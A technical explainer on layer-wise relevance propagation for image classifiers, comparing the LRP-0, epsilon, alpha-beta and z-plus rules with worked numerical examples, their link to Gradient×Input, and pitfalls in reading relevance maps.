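# Layer-wise relevance propagation for image classifiers: how the epsilon, alpha-beta and gamma rules differ

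## What a relevance map shows and how it is computed

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single prediction of a neural network. When a network labels a photograph "castle", LRP starts from the score for "castle" and passes it backward through the network, one layer at a time, until every pixel has a share of the score, called its relevance. Positive relevance counts as evidence for the castle and negative relevance as evidence against it. A relevance map is a picture of all the shares, usually with red for positive pixels and blue for negative ones. Researchers use such maps to check what a classifier relies on. For example, Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2026), in *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, show a group of horse photographs in which the relevance lies mainly on a copyright notice at the bottom edge, a sign that the classifier had learned to rely on the notice.

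LRP is a family of rules for dividing a neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it. The epsilon, alpha-beta and gamma rules can produce visibly different maps from the same network and photograph. All three modify a basic rule, LRP-0, which works backward through the network and divides each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions to its weighted sum.

### From pixels to a logit

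An image classifier takes in a grid of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, or about 150,000 in all. The network transforms them in layers of neurons, and each neuron holds one number, its activation. To compute the activation of neuron j, the network multiplies each activation aᵢ in the layer below by a weight wᵢⱼ that it learned in training, adds up the products, and adds a constant, the bias bⱼ:

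zᵢⱼ = aᵢ · wᵢⱼ

zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ + bⱼ

aⱼ = max(0, zⱼ)

The product zᵢⱼ is neuron i's contribution to neuron j, and zⱼ is neuron j's input sum. The last line is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces a negative input sum with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged.

For example, a neuron with no bias might have three inputs with activations 2, 3 and 7 and weights 3, 1 and −1. Each input contributes its activation times its weight, so the contributions are +6, +3 and −7. They sum to 2, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. The third input has the largest activation but lowers the sum because its weight is negative.

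A convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights at every position of the image, so each of its neurons takes input from only a patch. Each neuron still computes a weighted sum of the layer's inputs, with most of the weights equal to zero, so any rule for dividing up a weighted sum also works for a convolution. A max-pooling layer shrinks the grid of activations by keeping only the largest from each small block, often two by two. The last layers usually connect every neuron to every neuron of the layer before, and the final layer has one neuron for each class. The input sums of these final neurons are the logits. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, but LRP normally explains the logit itself.

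VGG-16, a popular convolutional network, has 16 such layers and 138 million weights, and needs 15.5 billion elementary operations to classify one image (Samek, Arras and colleagues, *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*). Montavon (2016), in *Tutorial*, runs it on a photograph of a castle beside a road. "Castle" gets the highest logit, 11.029, and "church" the second highest, 9.522. "Street sign" and "traffic light" score about 7.1 each, since the photograph contains those too. LRP has to divide the "castle" logit among the pixels.

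### What the shares should mean

In 2015 Bach, Binder and colleagues, in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, set out to write a classifier's score f(x) for an image x as a sum with one term for each of its V pixels:

f(x) ≈ R₁ + R₂ + … + R_V

They wanted a positive term to mean evidence that the structure is present and a negative term to mean evidence that it is absent. They started from a yes-or-no classifier for which a score of zero means complete uncertainty. A logit in a thousand-class network has no such threshold, because the predicted class is whichever scores highest. A map of the castle score of 11.029 therefore explains that score and not its lead over "church", since a tower might well support both classes.

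For a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, the obvious measure of a pixel's relevance is its contribution to the score, which is the pixel's value times its weight. Samek and colleagues contrast this with sensitivity analysis, which measures how fast the score changes when a pixel changes. In the linear case the sensitivity is just the weight, so it is the same for every image, whether or not the feature appears there.

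Relevance can also fall on places where nothing is drawn. Bach and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits from MNIST, with white pixels coded as −1 and black ones as +1. When they explained the class "4" for a handwritten 4, the blank gap at the top of the digit received strong positive relevance. When they explained "9" for the same digit, the gap received negative relevance, because a 9 would have a stroke there. If white had been coded as 0, the blank pixels would have contributed nothing to the first layer, and a rule that distributes relevance in proportion to contributions would have given them none.

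### Conservation, and why it settles little

A deep network is not a weighted sum of its pixels, but each of its layers nearly is. LRP exploits this by requiring the total relevance to stay the same from layer to layer:

f(x) = … = Σⱼ Rⱼ = Σᵢ Rᵢ = … = Σ R(pixels)

Here j indexes the neurons of one layer and i those of the layer below. Bach and colleagues apply this constraint at each neuron. A neuron's relevance is the sum of what it receives from above, and the amounts it sends down must add up to that relevance. If both conditions hold at every neuron, the layer totals agree.

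Conservation alone does not guarantee a sensible answer. The same paper gives a counterexample, a rule that divides the score in proportion to the absolute value of each contribution. The shares add up to the score, but they all have the same sign as the score, so whenever the classifier reports a castle, every pixel counts as evidence for the castle.

The absolute-value rule can give the most positive relevance to an input that worked against the neuron. In the three-input neuron, the contributions are 6, 3 and −7, and their absolute values add up to 16. If the neuron holds relevance 2, the rule returns 0.75, 0.375 and 0.875. These add up to 2, but the largest share goes to the input with contribution −7, the only negative one. For a linear classifier, Bach and colleagues prefer to keep each signed contribution and give every input an equal part of the bias. With no bias, this returns 6,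 3 and −7, which also add up to 2.

### LRP-0 and the backward pass

LRP-0 extends the signed split to every layer of the network. The relevance of neuron i is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

where the sum runs over all the neurons j that i feeds. Each neuron j hands down its relevance in proportion to the signed contributions it received. For the three-input neuron, with input sum 2 and relevance 2, the fractions are 6/2, 3/2 and −7/2, and LRP-0 returns 6, 3 and −7. The fractions add up to 1, although none of them lies between 0 and 1. Conservation limits the net amount only: a relevance of 2 has become 9 units of positive relevance and 7 of negative.

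The sign of a share depends on the sign of the contribution relative to the input sum and the sign of the relevance from the layer above. Suppose the same neuron detects evidence against the castle and has relevance −2. LRP-0 then assigns its inputs −6, −3 and +7. The third input now counts in favour of the castle because it reduced the activation of a neuron that counted against it. A red pixel can therefore mark either direct evidence for a class or the suppression of evidence against it, and the finished map does not distinguish the two.

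Montavon breaks the computation for one layer into four steps:

1. Compute the input sum zⱼ of every neuron in the upper layer, as in the forward pass.
2. Divide the relevance of each upper neuron by its input sum: sⱼ = Rⱼ / zⱼ.
3. Send these ratios back down through the weights: cᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · sⱼ.
4. Multiply by the activation of each lower neuron: Rᵢ = aᵢ · cᵢ.

For the three-input neuron, step 2 gives 2/2 = 1, step 3 gives the weights 3, 1 and −1, and step 4 multiplies them by the activations 2, 3 and 7. When a lower neuron feeds several upper ones, step 3 adds up the contributions from each. A neuron that receives +6 from one and −4 from another ends with 2, and the opposite signs are no longer visible in the layers below. Because step 4 multiplies by the activation, a neuron with activation zero gets no relevance.

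To explain "castle", the pass starts with relevance 11.029 on the castle neuron and zero on the other 999. It then repeats the four steps down to the first layer, copying the relevance unchanged through each ReLU. The pass takes about as much computation as one backward pass in training, and Samek and colleagues put the speed at hundreds of explanations per second on graphics processors.

In Montavon's final map, the outline of the castle is red, while a traffic sign and a roof on the left are blue. Montavon made the map with a composite, which applies different rules in different layers. This composite used LRP-0 only near the output and a special rule for the pixels, so the map doesn't show what LRP-0 would produce alone.

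### Biases and pooling

The three-input neuron has no bias, but most neurons in a real network do, and the bias takes part in the input sum without being an input that could pass relevance further down. Bach and colleagues work out the effect for LRP-0. The total that reaches the inputs of neuron j is

Rⱼ · (1 − bⱼ / zⱼ)

If the example neuron has a bias of +2, its input sum rises to 4. If its relevance is also 4, LRP-0 still assigns 6, 3 and −7 to the inputs. These total 2, so the bias has absorbed the other 2. With a bias of −1, the input sum and the relevance are both 1, but the inputs again receive a total of 2, so the bias has added 1 unit of relevance that did not come from the layer above. These gains and losses accumulate over the layers.

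Anders and colleagues state the conservation principle as an equality between the pixels' total relevance and the explained score, but they also include the bias in the denominator of LRP-0. With that formula, the two are exactly equal only if the biases are zero or their effects cancel. Samek and colleagues call conservation approximate for this reason. Spreading the bias's share over the inputs restores exact conservation but also gives relevance to inputs that contributed nothing.

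Relevance can be passed back through a max-pooling layer in different ways. Samek and colleagues describe a winner-take-all convention, which gives all the relevance to the largest activation in a block because it alone determined the output. Montavon's tutorial treats the layer in the backward pass as if it had averaged the block. If a block holds activations 5, 2, 1 and 0 and the pooled neuron has relevance 8, winner-take-all returns 8, 0, 0 and 0, while averaging followed by LRP-0 returns 5, 2, 1 and 0. Both conserve the total of 8, but the first follows the network's computation more closely and the second spreads relevance more smoothly. Two studies that use the same LRP rule can therefore produce somewhat different maps if they handle max-pooling differently.

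### From relevances to a picture

The backward pass ends with three relevances per pixel, one for each colour channel. The usual next step is to add them, as Montavon does. If a pixel has +3 in red, 0 in green and −3 in blue, the sum is zero and the pixel looks irrelevant. Some authors add absolute values instead, which avoids the cancellation but discards the sign.

To display the sums as colours, Bach and colleagues divide every pixel's relevance by the largest absolute value in the map, so that all values lie between −1 and +1. The documentation of the LRP software Zennit, *Visualizing Results*, recommends the same scaling for signed relevances, and a palette that runs from blue through white to red with white at zero. It also shows the effect of scaling that is not symmetric around zero. If the software stretches values from −0.5 to 1 over the whole palette, zero falls a third of the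 way along, in the blue half, and the map looks mostly negative when it is not.

Even a correctly centred picture doesn't show the total relevance. Dividing relevances of 6, 3 and −7 by their largest absolute value gives 0.86, 0.43 and −1. A rule that returned 0.6, 0.3 and −0.7 would produce the same picture, although its relevances add up to 0.2 instead of 2. The colours therefore don't show whether a rule conserved the score or lost nine tenths of it between the output and the input. The same deep red can also stand for different amounts of evidence in two maps, and a single extreme pixel makes all the others pale.

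Bach and colleagues warn that scaling each map separately can also amplify noise into prominent patches if the image contains none of the classes. Their remedy is to divide a whole set of maps by one common maximum, which preserves the differences in magnitude between them. In a comparison between rules, a common scale or a printed total for each map would also show these differences.

### Several rules for one aim

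Bach and colleagues defined LRP by a set of constraints, and they state that different algorithms with different results may satisfy them. They suggest one further condition, that the larger of two positive contributions to a neuron should never receive the smaller share of relevance. The absolute-value split also meets this condition. The reason to reject it is that we want signs to be meaningful. LRP-0 makes them meaningful through sign reversal, but Bach and colleagues explicitly do not require that reversal.

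The 2015 paper offers the epsilon and alpha-beta rules as alternatives to LRP-0, and the gamma rule followed in 2019. All of them start from the same score and the same contributions. Given +6, +3 and −7, they return different numbers, and the differences compound from layer to layer. If one map of the castle shows a blue street sign and another map from the same network and photograph shows none, the difference comes from the rule. This leaves the question of which map, if either, describes how the street sign affected the castle's score.

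## The epsilon rule and its link to the gradient

The epsilon rule is LRP-0 with a larger denominator. Bach and colleagues added it because LRP-0 divides by a neuron's input sum, so the shares can grow without limit as that sum approaches zero. If the contributions to the three-input neuron are 6, 3 and −8.9, its input sum is only 0.1, and LRP-0 splits a relevance of 2 into 120, 60 and −178. These shares still add up to 2, but a neuron that barely fired now dominates the map.

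The epsilon rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

Here ε is a positive constant that the user chooses, and sign(zⱼ) is −1 for a negative input sum and +1 otherwise. The sign ensures that ε always moves the denominator away from zero. Without it, ε = 1 would turn an input sum of −1 into a denominator of zero. In a ReLU network, the negative case matters only at the output, for a class with a negative logit, because a hidden neuron with a negative input sum has zero activation and therefore no relevance.

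### Relevance lost to epsilon

In the original example the contributions are 6, 3 and −7, and the input sum and the relevance are both 2. With ε = 1 the denominator is 3, and the inputs receive 4, 2 and −4.67. The total is 1.33 instead of 2, and the missing 0.67 does not reappear anywhere in the map. A neuron without a bias passes on the fraction zⱼ / (zⱼ + ε) of its relevance:

| Input sum | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
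|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 99.95% | 95% | 67% |
| 50 | over 99.99% | 99.8% | 98% |

A bias also absorbs or adds relevance. For a positive input sum, Bach and colleagues give the total relevance that reaches the inputs as Rⱼ · (1 − (bⱼ + ε) / (zⱼ + ε)), which approaches zero as epsilon grows.

An epsilon of 0.001 does little more than prevent division by zero. In a layer with input sums like these, an epsilon of 1 removes most of the relevance of weakly active neurons and leaves strongly active ones almost untouched. For a given epsilon, the fraction removed depends only on the input sum, not on the individual contributions. Contributions of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 add up to 0.1, and so do contributions of 60, 30 and −89.9. With ε = 1, both neurons lose 91% of their relevance, although the first has hardly any input and the second has strong inputs that nearly cancel.

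Epsilon scales all the shares that a neuron passes down by the same factor, so it never changes their signs or proportions. It can still change the sign of a pixel's relevance, because it shrinks the shares from some neurons more than others. Suppose a lower neuron would receive +6 from a neuron with input sum 1 and −4 from a neuron with input sum 9. Under LRP-0 it ends with +2. With ε = 1 it receives +3 and −3.6, and ends with −0.6.

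Whether a given epsilon is small depends on the layer. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's scores unchanged. The example neuron then has an input sum of 20, and with ε = 1 it passes on 95% of its relevance instead of 67%. A reader therefore cannot tell from "ε = 0.25" alone how much relevance the rule filtered out. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes the value of epsilon as somewhat arbitrary, with more effect when the denominator is smaller. Setting epsilon to a fixed fraction of a layer's typical input sum avoids this dependence on scale.

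### Why LRP-0 equals Gradient×Input

The gradient of a class score contains its derivative with respect to each pixel, which measures how sensitive the score is to that pixel. Gradient×Input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, showed that LRP-0 gives exactly the same map in a network of ReLU and max-pooling units. The proof works backward from the output to show that every neuron has relevance Rⱼ = aⱼ · gⱼ, where aⱼ is the neuron's activation and gⱼ is the derivative of the explained logit with respect to aⱼ.

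1. At the output, the relevance is the logit itself, and the derivative of the logit with respect to itself is 1. The claim holds there.
2. Suppose it holds for one layer. Substituting aⱼ · gⱼ for Rⱼ in LRP-0, and aᵢ · wᵢⱼ for the contribution, gives Rᵢ = aᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · (aⱼ / zⱼ) · gⱼ for the layer below.
3. The ratio aⱼ / zⱼ is 1 if the ReLU is on, since its output then equals its input, and 0 if it is off. These are also the two slopes of the ReLU.
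4. The sum is therefore the chain rule for the derivative with respect to aᵢ. It equals gᵢ, so Rᵢ = aᵢ · gᵢ and the claim holds for the lower layer too.
5. In a max-pooling block, the winner has the same activation as the pooled neuron and the same derivative, so it gets the same relevance. The other neurons in the block get zero from both methods, provided LRP uses the winner-take-all convention.

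At the bottom layer the activations are the pixel values, and the formula becomes Gradient×Input.

In the following small network, LRP-0 gives the same result as multiplying the gradient by the input. The inputs are 2 and 1. Neuron A has weights 3 and −4, so its input sum is 2. Neuron B has weights 1 and 1, so its input sum is 3. The score is 2A − B, which is 1. LRP-0 gives A relevance 4 and B relevance −3. It then splits A's relevance into 12 and −8 and B's into −2 and −1, so the inputs receive 10 and −9. The derivatives of the score with respect to the inputs are 2·3 − 1 = 5 and 2·(−4) − 1 = −9. Multiplying these by the inputs also gives 10 and −9.

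With the epsilon rule, the ratio in step 3 becomes aⱼ / (zⱼ + ε). For an active neuron, this is the fraction in the table above, a little less than 1 if epsilon is small. An epsilon map is therefore Gradient×Input with a reduced slope at every active neuron. In the small network, ε = 0.01 gives 9.85 and −8.87, and ε = 1 gives 3.25 and −3.04. The reductions multiply from layer to layer, so a path through 16 neurons that each pass on 99% passes on 85% overall. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, state the equality for the epsilon rule itself, but their proof assumes a negligible epsilon.

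The equality also weakens the original reason for epsilon. In a ReLU network, a neuron with a tiny input sum has an equally tiny activation, so LRP-0 gives it a tiny relevance. If the neuron with input sum 0.1 has derivative 1, its relevance is 0.1 rather than 2. LRP-0 then sends down 6, 3 and −8.9 instead of 120, 60 and −178, because the small relevance cancels the small denominator. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that computing the map as Gradient×Input avoids the division, so it needs no stabiliser. In these networks a small epsilon solves only an implementation problem, but choosing a large one means deciding that neurons with small input sums should count less.

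This matters for reading published maps because many studies report only that they used "LRP". Anders and colleagues list the epsilon rule as the only LRP rule in the software packages Captum and DeepExplain. If a study used either package with a small epsilon on a ReLU network, its "LRP" map is close to Gradient×Input.

### Where the equality fails

The derivation holds only if the denominator includes the bias, because otherwise aⱼ / zⱼ does not equal the slope of the ReLU. Variants that spread the bias's share over the inputs, or that treat max-pooling as averaging in the backward pass, give different maps.

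Other activation functions break the equality at step 3. Ancona and colleagues show that LRP-0 then amounts to a modified gradient, in which the ratio f(z) / z replaces the slope of the activation function f. For tanh, an S-shaped function through zero, the ratio is the average slope between 0 and z, and it never exceeds 1. At z = 2 the ratio is 0.48 while the slope is 0.07, so the two maps differ.

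The sigmoid causes more trouble because its value at zero is 0.5. At z = 0.01 its slope is 0.25, but the ratio is about 50, and it grows without limit as z approaches zero. This produces the unbounded shares that worried Bach and colleagues. Ancona and colleagues trained digit classifiers with sigmoid or softplus activations (softplus is a smoothed ReLU that is also positive at zero). In these networks, the epsilon rule concentrated the relevance on a few pixels and gave no meaningful map. They suspect that the unbounded ratio is the cause.

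Some recent image classifiers do not use ReLUs either. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, compared LRP-0 with Gradient×Input on ConvNeXt-Tiny, which uses GELU, a smooth activation function that lets some negative values through. The network also rescales each layer's activations by their standard deviation. Their version of LRP-0 holds that standard deviation constant, while the gradient accounts for its changes. The rank correlation between the two methods' maps was only 0.12. Results about the gradient therefore carry over to epsilon maps of VGG-16, but not necessarily to maps of newer networks.

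### Evidence that switches a neuron off

Where the equality holds, LRP-0 also shares the gradient's limitations. For example, an inactive ReLU has slope zero, so nothing that helped switch it off receives relevance through it. In a two-input example from Shrikumar and colleagues, the output is 0.5 when both inputs are 0. When both are −1, a ReLU switches off and the output falls to 0.1. Both derivatives are then zero, so LRP-0 gives both inputs zero relevance even though they lowered the output. Their method, DeepLIFT, compares each activation with its value for a reference input, here all zeros. It assigns the inputs −0.13 and −0.27, which add up to the change of −0.4.

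The same can happen in a trained network. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise DNA sequences that contain two particular patterns. DeepLIFT gave both patterns large scores, while Gradient×Input missed one of them. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), a later paper on DeepLIFT, also lists saturation as an unsolved problem for Gradient×Input. If a feature has already pushed a neuron onto a flat part of its response, the derivative is zero however much the feature mattered. In the castle photograph, a street sign that switched off a castle-detecting neuron would get no blue from that neuron, so the absence of blue on the sign in an LRP-0 map is weak evidence that the sign had no effect.

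### Shattered gradients

In a deep network, the gradient can change almost completely between two similar inputs. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied this in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, using networks with a single number as input, 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer, and random weights, as at the start of training. They computed the derivative of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative drifted like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated.

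The reason is the number of paths through the network. A derivative is a sum over all paths from the input to the output whose ReLUs are all on, and each path adds the product of its weights. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that a typical input switches on half of the neurons in each layer, and that two typical inputs both switch on the same quarter. So half of the neurons that are on for one input are also on for the other. The fraction of shared paths therefore halves with each layer, and the correlation between the two derivatives falls as 1/2ᴸ for L layers, reaching about 0.001 after ten.

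Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow this decay considerably. With the usual rescaling of activations, the correlation falls roughly as 1/√L. LRP-0 maps may therefore be less noisy for networks with skip connections than for plain networks of the same depth, though this prediction comes from networks with random weights.

Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce shattering, so their rate cannot be applied directly to a trained classifier. They also compare derivatives at different inputs, whereas a relevance map is used to compare different pixels of one input. Convolution roughly links the two comparisons. If a network gives the same score to a photograph and to a copy shifted one pixel to the left, the derivative for a pixel in the copy equals the derivative for that pixel's right-hand neighbour in the original. If the gradient differs greatly between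 the photograph and the copy, neighbouring pixels therefore have unrelated derivatives, often with opposite signs. This argument is only approximate for networks with pooling or fully connected layers.

Trained networks show the expected pattern. Gibaru and Nyiri found that half of the relevance in LRP-0 maps on VGG-16 was negative, with signs alternating from pixel to pixel. Ancona and colleagues saw similar fine-grained noise on Inception V3, another deep image classifier, in all the gradient-based methods they tested. A viewer sees a fine mix of red and blue and may find it hard to make out the castle.

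### Jumps when a ReLU switches on

A ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 when it switches on, and the LRP-0 map changes just as abruptly. Suppose a neuron has contributions 6, 3 and −9, and the derivative of the score with respect to its activation is 1. The contributions sum to zero, so the neuron is off and passes no relevance to its inputs. If the first contribution rises to 6.01, the neuron's activation and relevance both become 0.01, and LRP-0 splits this relevance into 6.01, 3 and −9. The third input's relevance has dropped from 0 to −9, although the score has risen by only 0.01.

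Gibaru and Nyiri prove the general result that the size of the jump depends on the contributions that cancel at the neuron, not on how much the image changed. The changes in relevance sum to zero over the pixels and biases, so a jump can occur without violating conservation, and checking conservation will not detect it.

Epsilon turns the jump into a slope, because the fraction zⱼ / (zⱼ + ε) rises from zero as the neuron switches on. With ε = 1, the neuron with input sum 0.01 passes on 1% of its relevance, and its inputs receive about 0.06, 0.03 and −0.09. With ε = 0.000001, it passes on 99.99%, and the slope is so steep that it is practically still a jump. A large epsilon therefore reduces the relevance passed on by the neurons closest to switching, which should make the map steadier.

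Gibaru and Nyiri tested the effect of such switches by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to 40 photographs and recomputing VGG-16's relevance maps. The noise switched 176 of the 13.6 million ReLUs and changed which input was largest in 2,785 max-pooling blocks. The LRP-0 maps changed by 1.5%, measured by the sum of absolute differences, while maps from three rules that normalise positive and negative contributions separately changed by 0.06% to 0.11%.

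This fits the argument about ReLUs but does not isolate their effect, because the map can jump under any of the rules when a different input becomes the largest in a max-pooling block. A shift of 1.5% would be invisible in a picture, but it is notable because the median change in the class score was only 0.000005.

### Exact for small changes, hard to read

As long as no ReLU switches on or off and each max-pooling unit keeps selecting the same input, a network of these units is a linear function of the pixels plus a constant. LRP-0 divides the linear part exactly among the pixels. If a pixel has relevance 3 and its value falls by 1%, the score falls by 0.03. No other division of the score has this property for every pixel. The LRP-0 map also changes more with the explained class than maps from most other rules do, since the derivatives of two class scores can differ at every layer.

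However, the constant can make up most of the score. Gibaru and Nyiri found that, on 200 photographs, LRP-0 assigned on average 92% of the VGG-16 logit to the biases. For a castle score of 11, a similar split would mean that the pixel relevances sum to less than 1, because large positive and negative values mostly cancel.

People who look at a relevance map usually want to know about larger changes than 1% of one pixel. Covering the street sign, for example, would switch many ReLUs on or off, and the derivatives at the original photograph do not predict the output after that. Summing the relevance over the street sign does not help much either. If the positive relevance in its pixels totals +40 and the negative totals −41, the net is −1, and a 5% change in either total can make the net positive. In an occlusion test by Gibaru and Nyiri, LRP-0 ranked image patches barely better than chance.

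Raising epsilon makes the map less noisy, but the map no longer matches the local linear function, as it does under LRP-0, and more of the score is lost. Epsilon also does little to dampen strongly active neurons whose positive and negative contributions largely cancel. For example, a neuron with contributions 60, 50 and −90 has an input sum of 20 and passes on 95% of its relevance at ε = 1. For each unit of relevance it holds, its inputs still receive 2.9, 2.4 and −4.3.

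## The alpha-beta rule and the theory behind it

The alpha-beta rule limits the effect of such cancellation by normalising positive and negative contributions separately. Bach and colleagues offered it as a stabiliser that, unlike epsilon, does not leak relevance. The rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / zⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ, with α − β = 1 and β ≥ 0

Here zᵢⱼ⁺ is the contribution zᵢⱼ if it is positive and zero otherwise, and zⱼ⁺ is the sum of all positive contributions to neuron j. zᵢⱼ⁻ and zⱼ⁻ are the same quantities for negative contributions. A bias counts toward the sum that matches its sign. Both fractions lie between 0 and 1, so no input can receive more than α times the neuron's relevance, even when the positive and negative contributions nearly cancel.

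In the three-input neuron, the positive contributions 6 and 3 add up to 9, so their fractions are 2/3 and 1/3. The −7 is the only negative contribution, so its fraction is 1. If the neuron has relevance 2, the inputs receive:

| Rule | Input with +6 | Input with +3 | Input with −7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 6 | 3 | −7 | 2 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 2 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 2.67 | 1.33 | −2 | 2 |

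With α = 2 and β = 1, the neuron with contributions 60, 50 and −90, which the epsilon rule hardly damped, passes on 1.09, 0.91 and −1 for each unit of relevance it receives.

Biases still absorb or add relevance, but usually less than under LRP-0, because the rule divides a bias by the sum of the positive or negative contributions instead of the small difference between the two sums. When the example neuron had a bias of −1 and relevance 1, LRP-0 gave its inputs a total relevance of 2. With α = 2 and β = 1, the inputs receive 1.33, 0.67 and −0.875, or 1.125 in total.

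### Two notations

The 2015 paper writes the rule with a plus sign between the two terms and requires α + β = 1. Its ImageNet maps use α = 2 and β = −1. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) uses a minus sign and α − β = 1, as above, so the same setting is α = 2 and β = 1. Both notations remain in use, and mixing them changes the rule. Putting α = 2 and β = −1 into the formula with the minus sign would triple the total relevance at every layer.

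The original notation also allows both weights to be positive. Bach and colleagues use α = β = 1/2 to illustrate conservation. In the example neuron, this setting assigns the inputs relevances of 0.67, 0.33 and 1, so the input that made a negative contribution receives the largest positive share. The second notation excludes such settings by requiring β ≥ 0.

### Beta fixes the amount of negative relevance

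A neuron with relevance R and contributions of both signs sends αR to the inputs with positive contributions and −βR to those with negative contributions, regardless of the contributions' sizes. Suppose the third contribution is −0.1 instead of −7, and the relevance is still 2. LRP-0 then returns 1.35, 0.67 and −0.02, because almost nothing opposed the neuron. With α = 2 and β = 1, the inputs still receive 2.67, 1.33 and −2. The sizes of the contributions affect only how relevance is divided among inputs of the same sign. If two inputs contributed −5 and −2, the relevance of −2 would be divided into −1.43 and −0.57.

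Bach and colleagues defend a fixed ratio for ReLU networks on the grounds that a ReLU neuron fires only when its input sum is positive, so it is reasonable to give its negative contributions less relevance than its positive ones. They also say that the ratio of 1 to 2 explains why their ImageNet maps are mostly positive. The predominance of red in such a map therefore depends partly on the user's choice of β, and cannot measure how little evidence there was against the class.

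The ratio at each neuron changes on the way to the pixels, because positive and negative shares from different neurons cancel and a neuron with negative relevance reverses the signs it passes on. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, trained small networks on pairs of handwritten digits to output 100 if the pair contained a digit from 0 to 3, and 0 otherwise. With α = 2 and β = 1, the negative relevances in a map added up to −27 on average in the network with one detection layer and −42 in the network with two. With β = 0 there were none. The same setting worked well on the photograph classifier CaffeNet but tended to give overly sparse maps on the deeper GoogLeNet.

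Samek and colleagues recommend α = 2 and β = 1 for sharp maps that can show contradicting evidence. The rule keeps track of which inputs had negative contributions, so a blue street sign in the castle map shows where the contradicting evidence is, but the intensity of the blue depends heavily on β.

### The z-plus rule and the sign of the score

Setting α = 1 and β = 0 removes the negative side altogether and leaves the z-plus rule:

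Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

If the explained score is positive, every relevance in a z-plus map is positive or zero, because the backward pass starts with that score and each layer only multiplies relevances by non-negative fractions and adds up the results.

By the same argument, a negative score makes the whole map negative or zero, which can be misleading. Suppose the output neuron for an unlikely class has contributions 3, 1 and −6, so its logit is −2. LRP-0 returns 3, 1 and −6, because the logit and the sum of the contributions are both −2 and cancel. The z-plus rule returns −1.5, −0.5 and 0, so the two inputs that raised the score count against the class and the one that lowered it gets zero relevance. With α = 2 and β = 1 the result is −3, −1 and 2, which has the opposite sign to LRP-0 for every input. Anyone who explains a class other than the predicted one should therefore check the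 sign of its logit before reading the colours.

Under z-plus, all nonzero shares have the same sign as the score. This is also true of the absolute-value split that Bach and colleagues rejected, but that split gives an opposing input a share in proportion to its size, while z-plus gives it zero. A white area in a z-plus map may therefore be one that the network ignored or one that lowered the castle score.

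The rule is also called excitation backprop. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) derived the same formula in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, for locating objects in photographs. Their derivation uses a random walk that starts at an output neuron and moves down one layer at a time. At each neuron, the walk picks one of the inputs with a positive weight, with probability proportional to activation times weight. From the example neuron, it would go to the first input with probability 2/3 and to the second with probability 1/3. A neuron's score is the probability that the walk reaches it.

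Samek and colleagues point out that Excitation Backprop matches z-plus as long as activations are not negative. In practice, Excitation Backprop starts from a probability rather than the logit, so a negative logit cannot make its map negative. It also stops at a layer above the pixels, because pixel values may be negative after the usual mean subtraction. A study that compares "LRP" with "Excitation Backprop" may therefore be using the same rule for both, with different starting values and stopping points.

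### Neurons with contributions of one sign

The alpha-beta formula assumes that every neuron has both positive and negative contributions. If a neuron has only one kind, the fraction for the other is 0/0. Gibaru and Nyiri note that the literature leaves this assumption implicit, and that implementations drop the undefined term and leave the other term's weight unchanged.

If a neuron has relevance 2 and contributions 6, 3 and 1, the usual implementation with α = 2 and β = 1 assigns its inputs relevances of 2.4, 1.2 and 0.4. These total 4, twice the neuron's own relevance. Along a path of five such neurons, relevance would grow by a factor of 32. The z-plus rule avoids this doubling because its α is 1.

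In the opposite case, a neuron has no positive contributions. If biases count as contributions, this can happen only at the output, because such a hidden neuron would be inactive. For example, an output neuron with contributions −2 and −1 has a logit of −3. With α = 2 and β = 1, its inputs receive relevances of 2 and 1, which add up to 3 instead of −3. With z-plus, they receive no relevance, so the map is empty.

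Gibaru and Nyiri show the effect in a small network with a score of 6. One of its hidden neurons has relevance 12 and contributions 2, 1 and 1. The usual implementation passes a total of 24 from this neuron to the layer below, and the input relevances add up to 18. When a neuron has only positive or only negative contributions, their repair, LRPN, gives those contributions a total weight of 1. The hidden neuron then passes on 6, 3 and 3, and the input relevances add up to 6.

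With this repair and α = 2, β = 1, the relevance assigned to the input pixels and VGG-16's biases sums to the logit, up to rounding error. On average, the biases receive 32% of the logit, compared with 16% under z-plus and far more under LRP-0. About 20% of the relevance in the pixel maps is negative.

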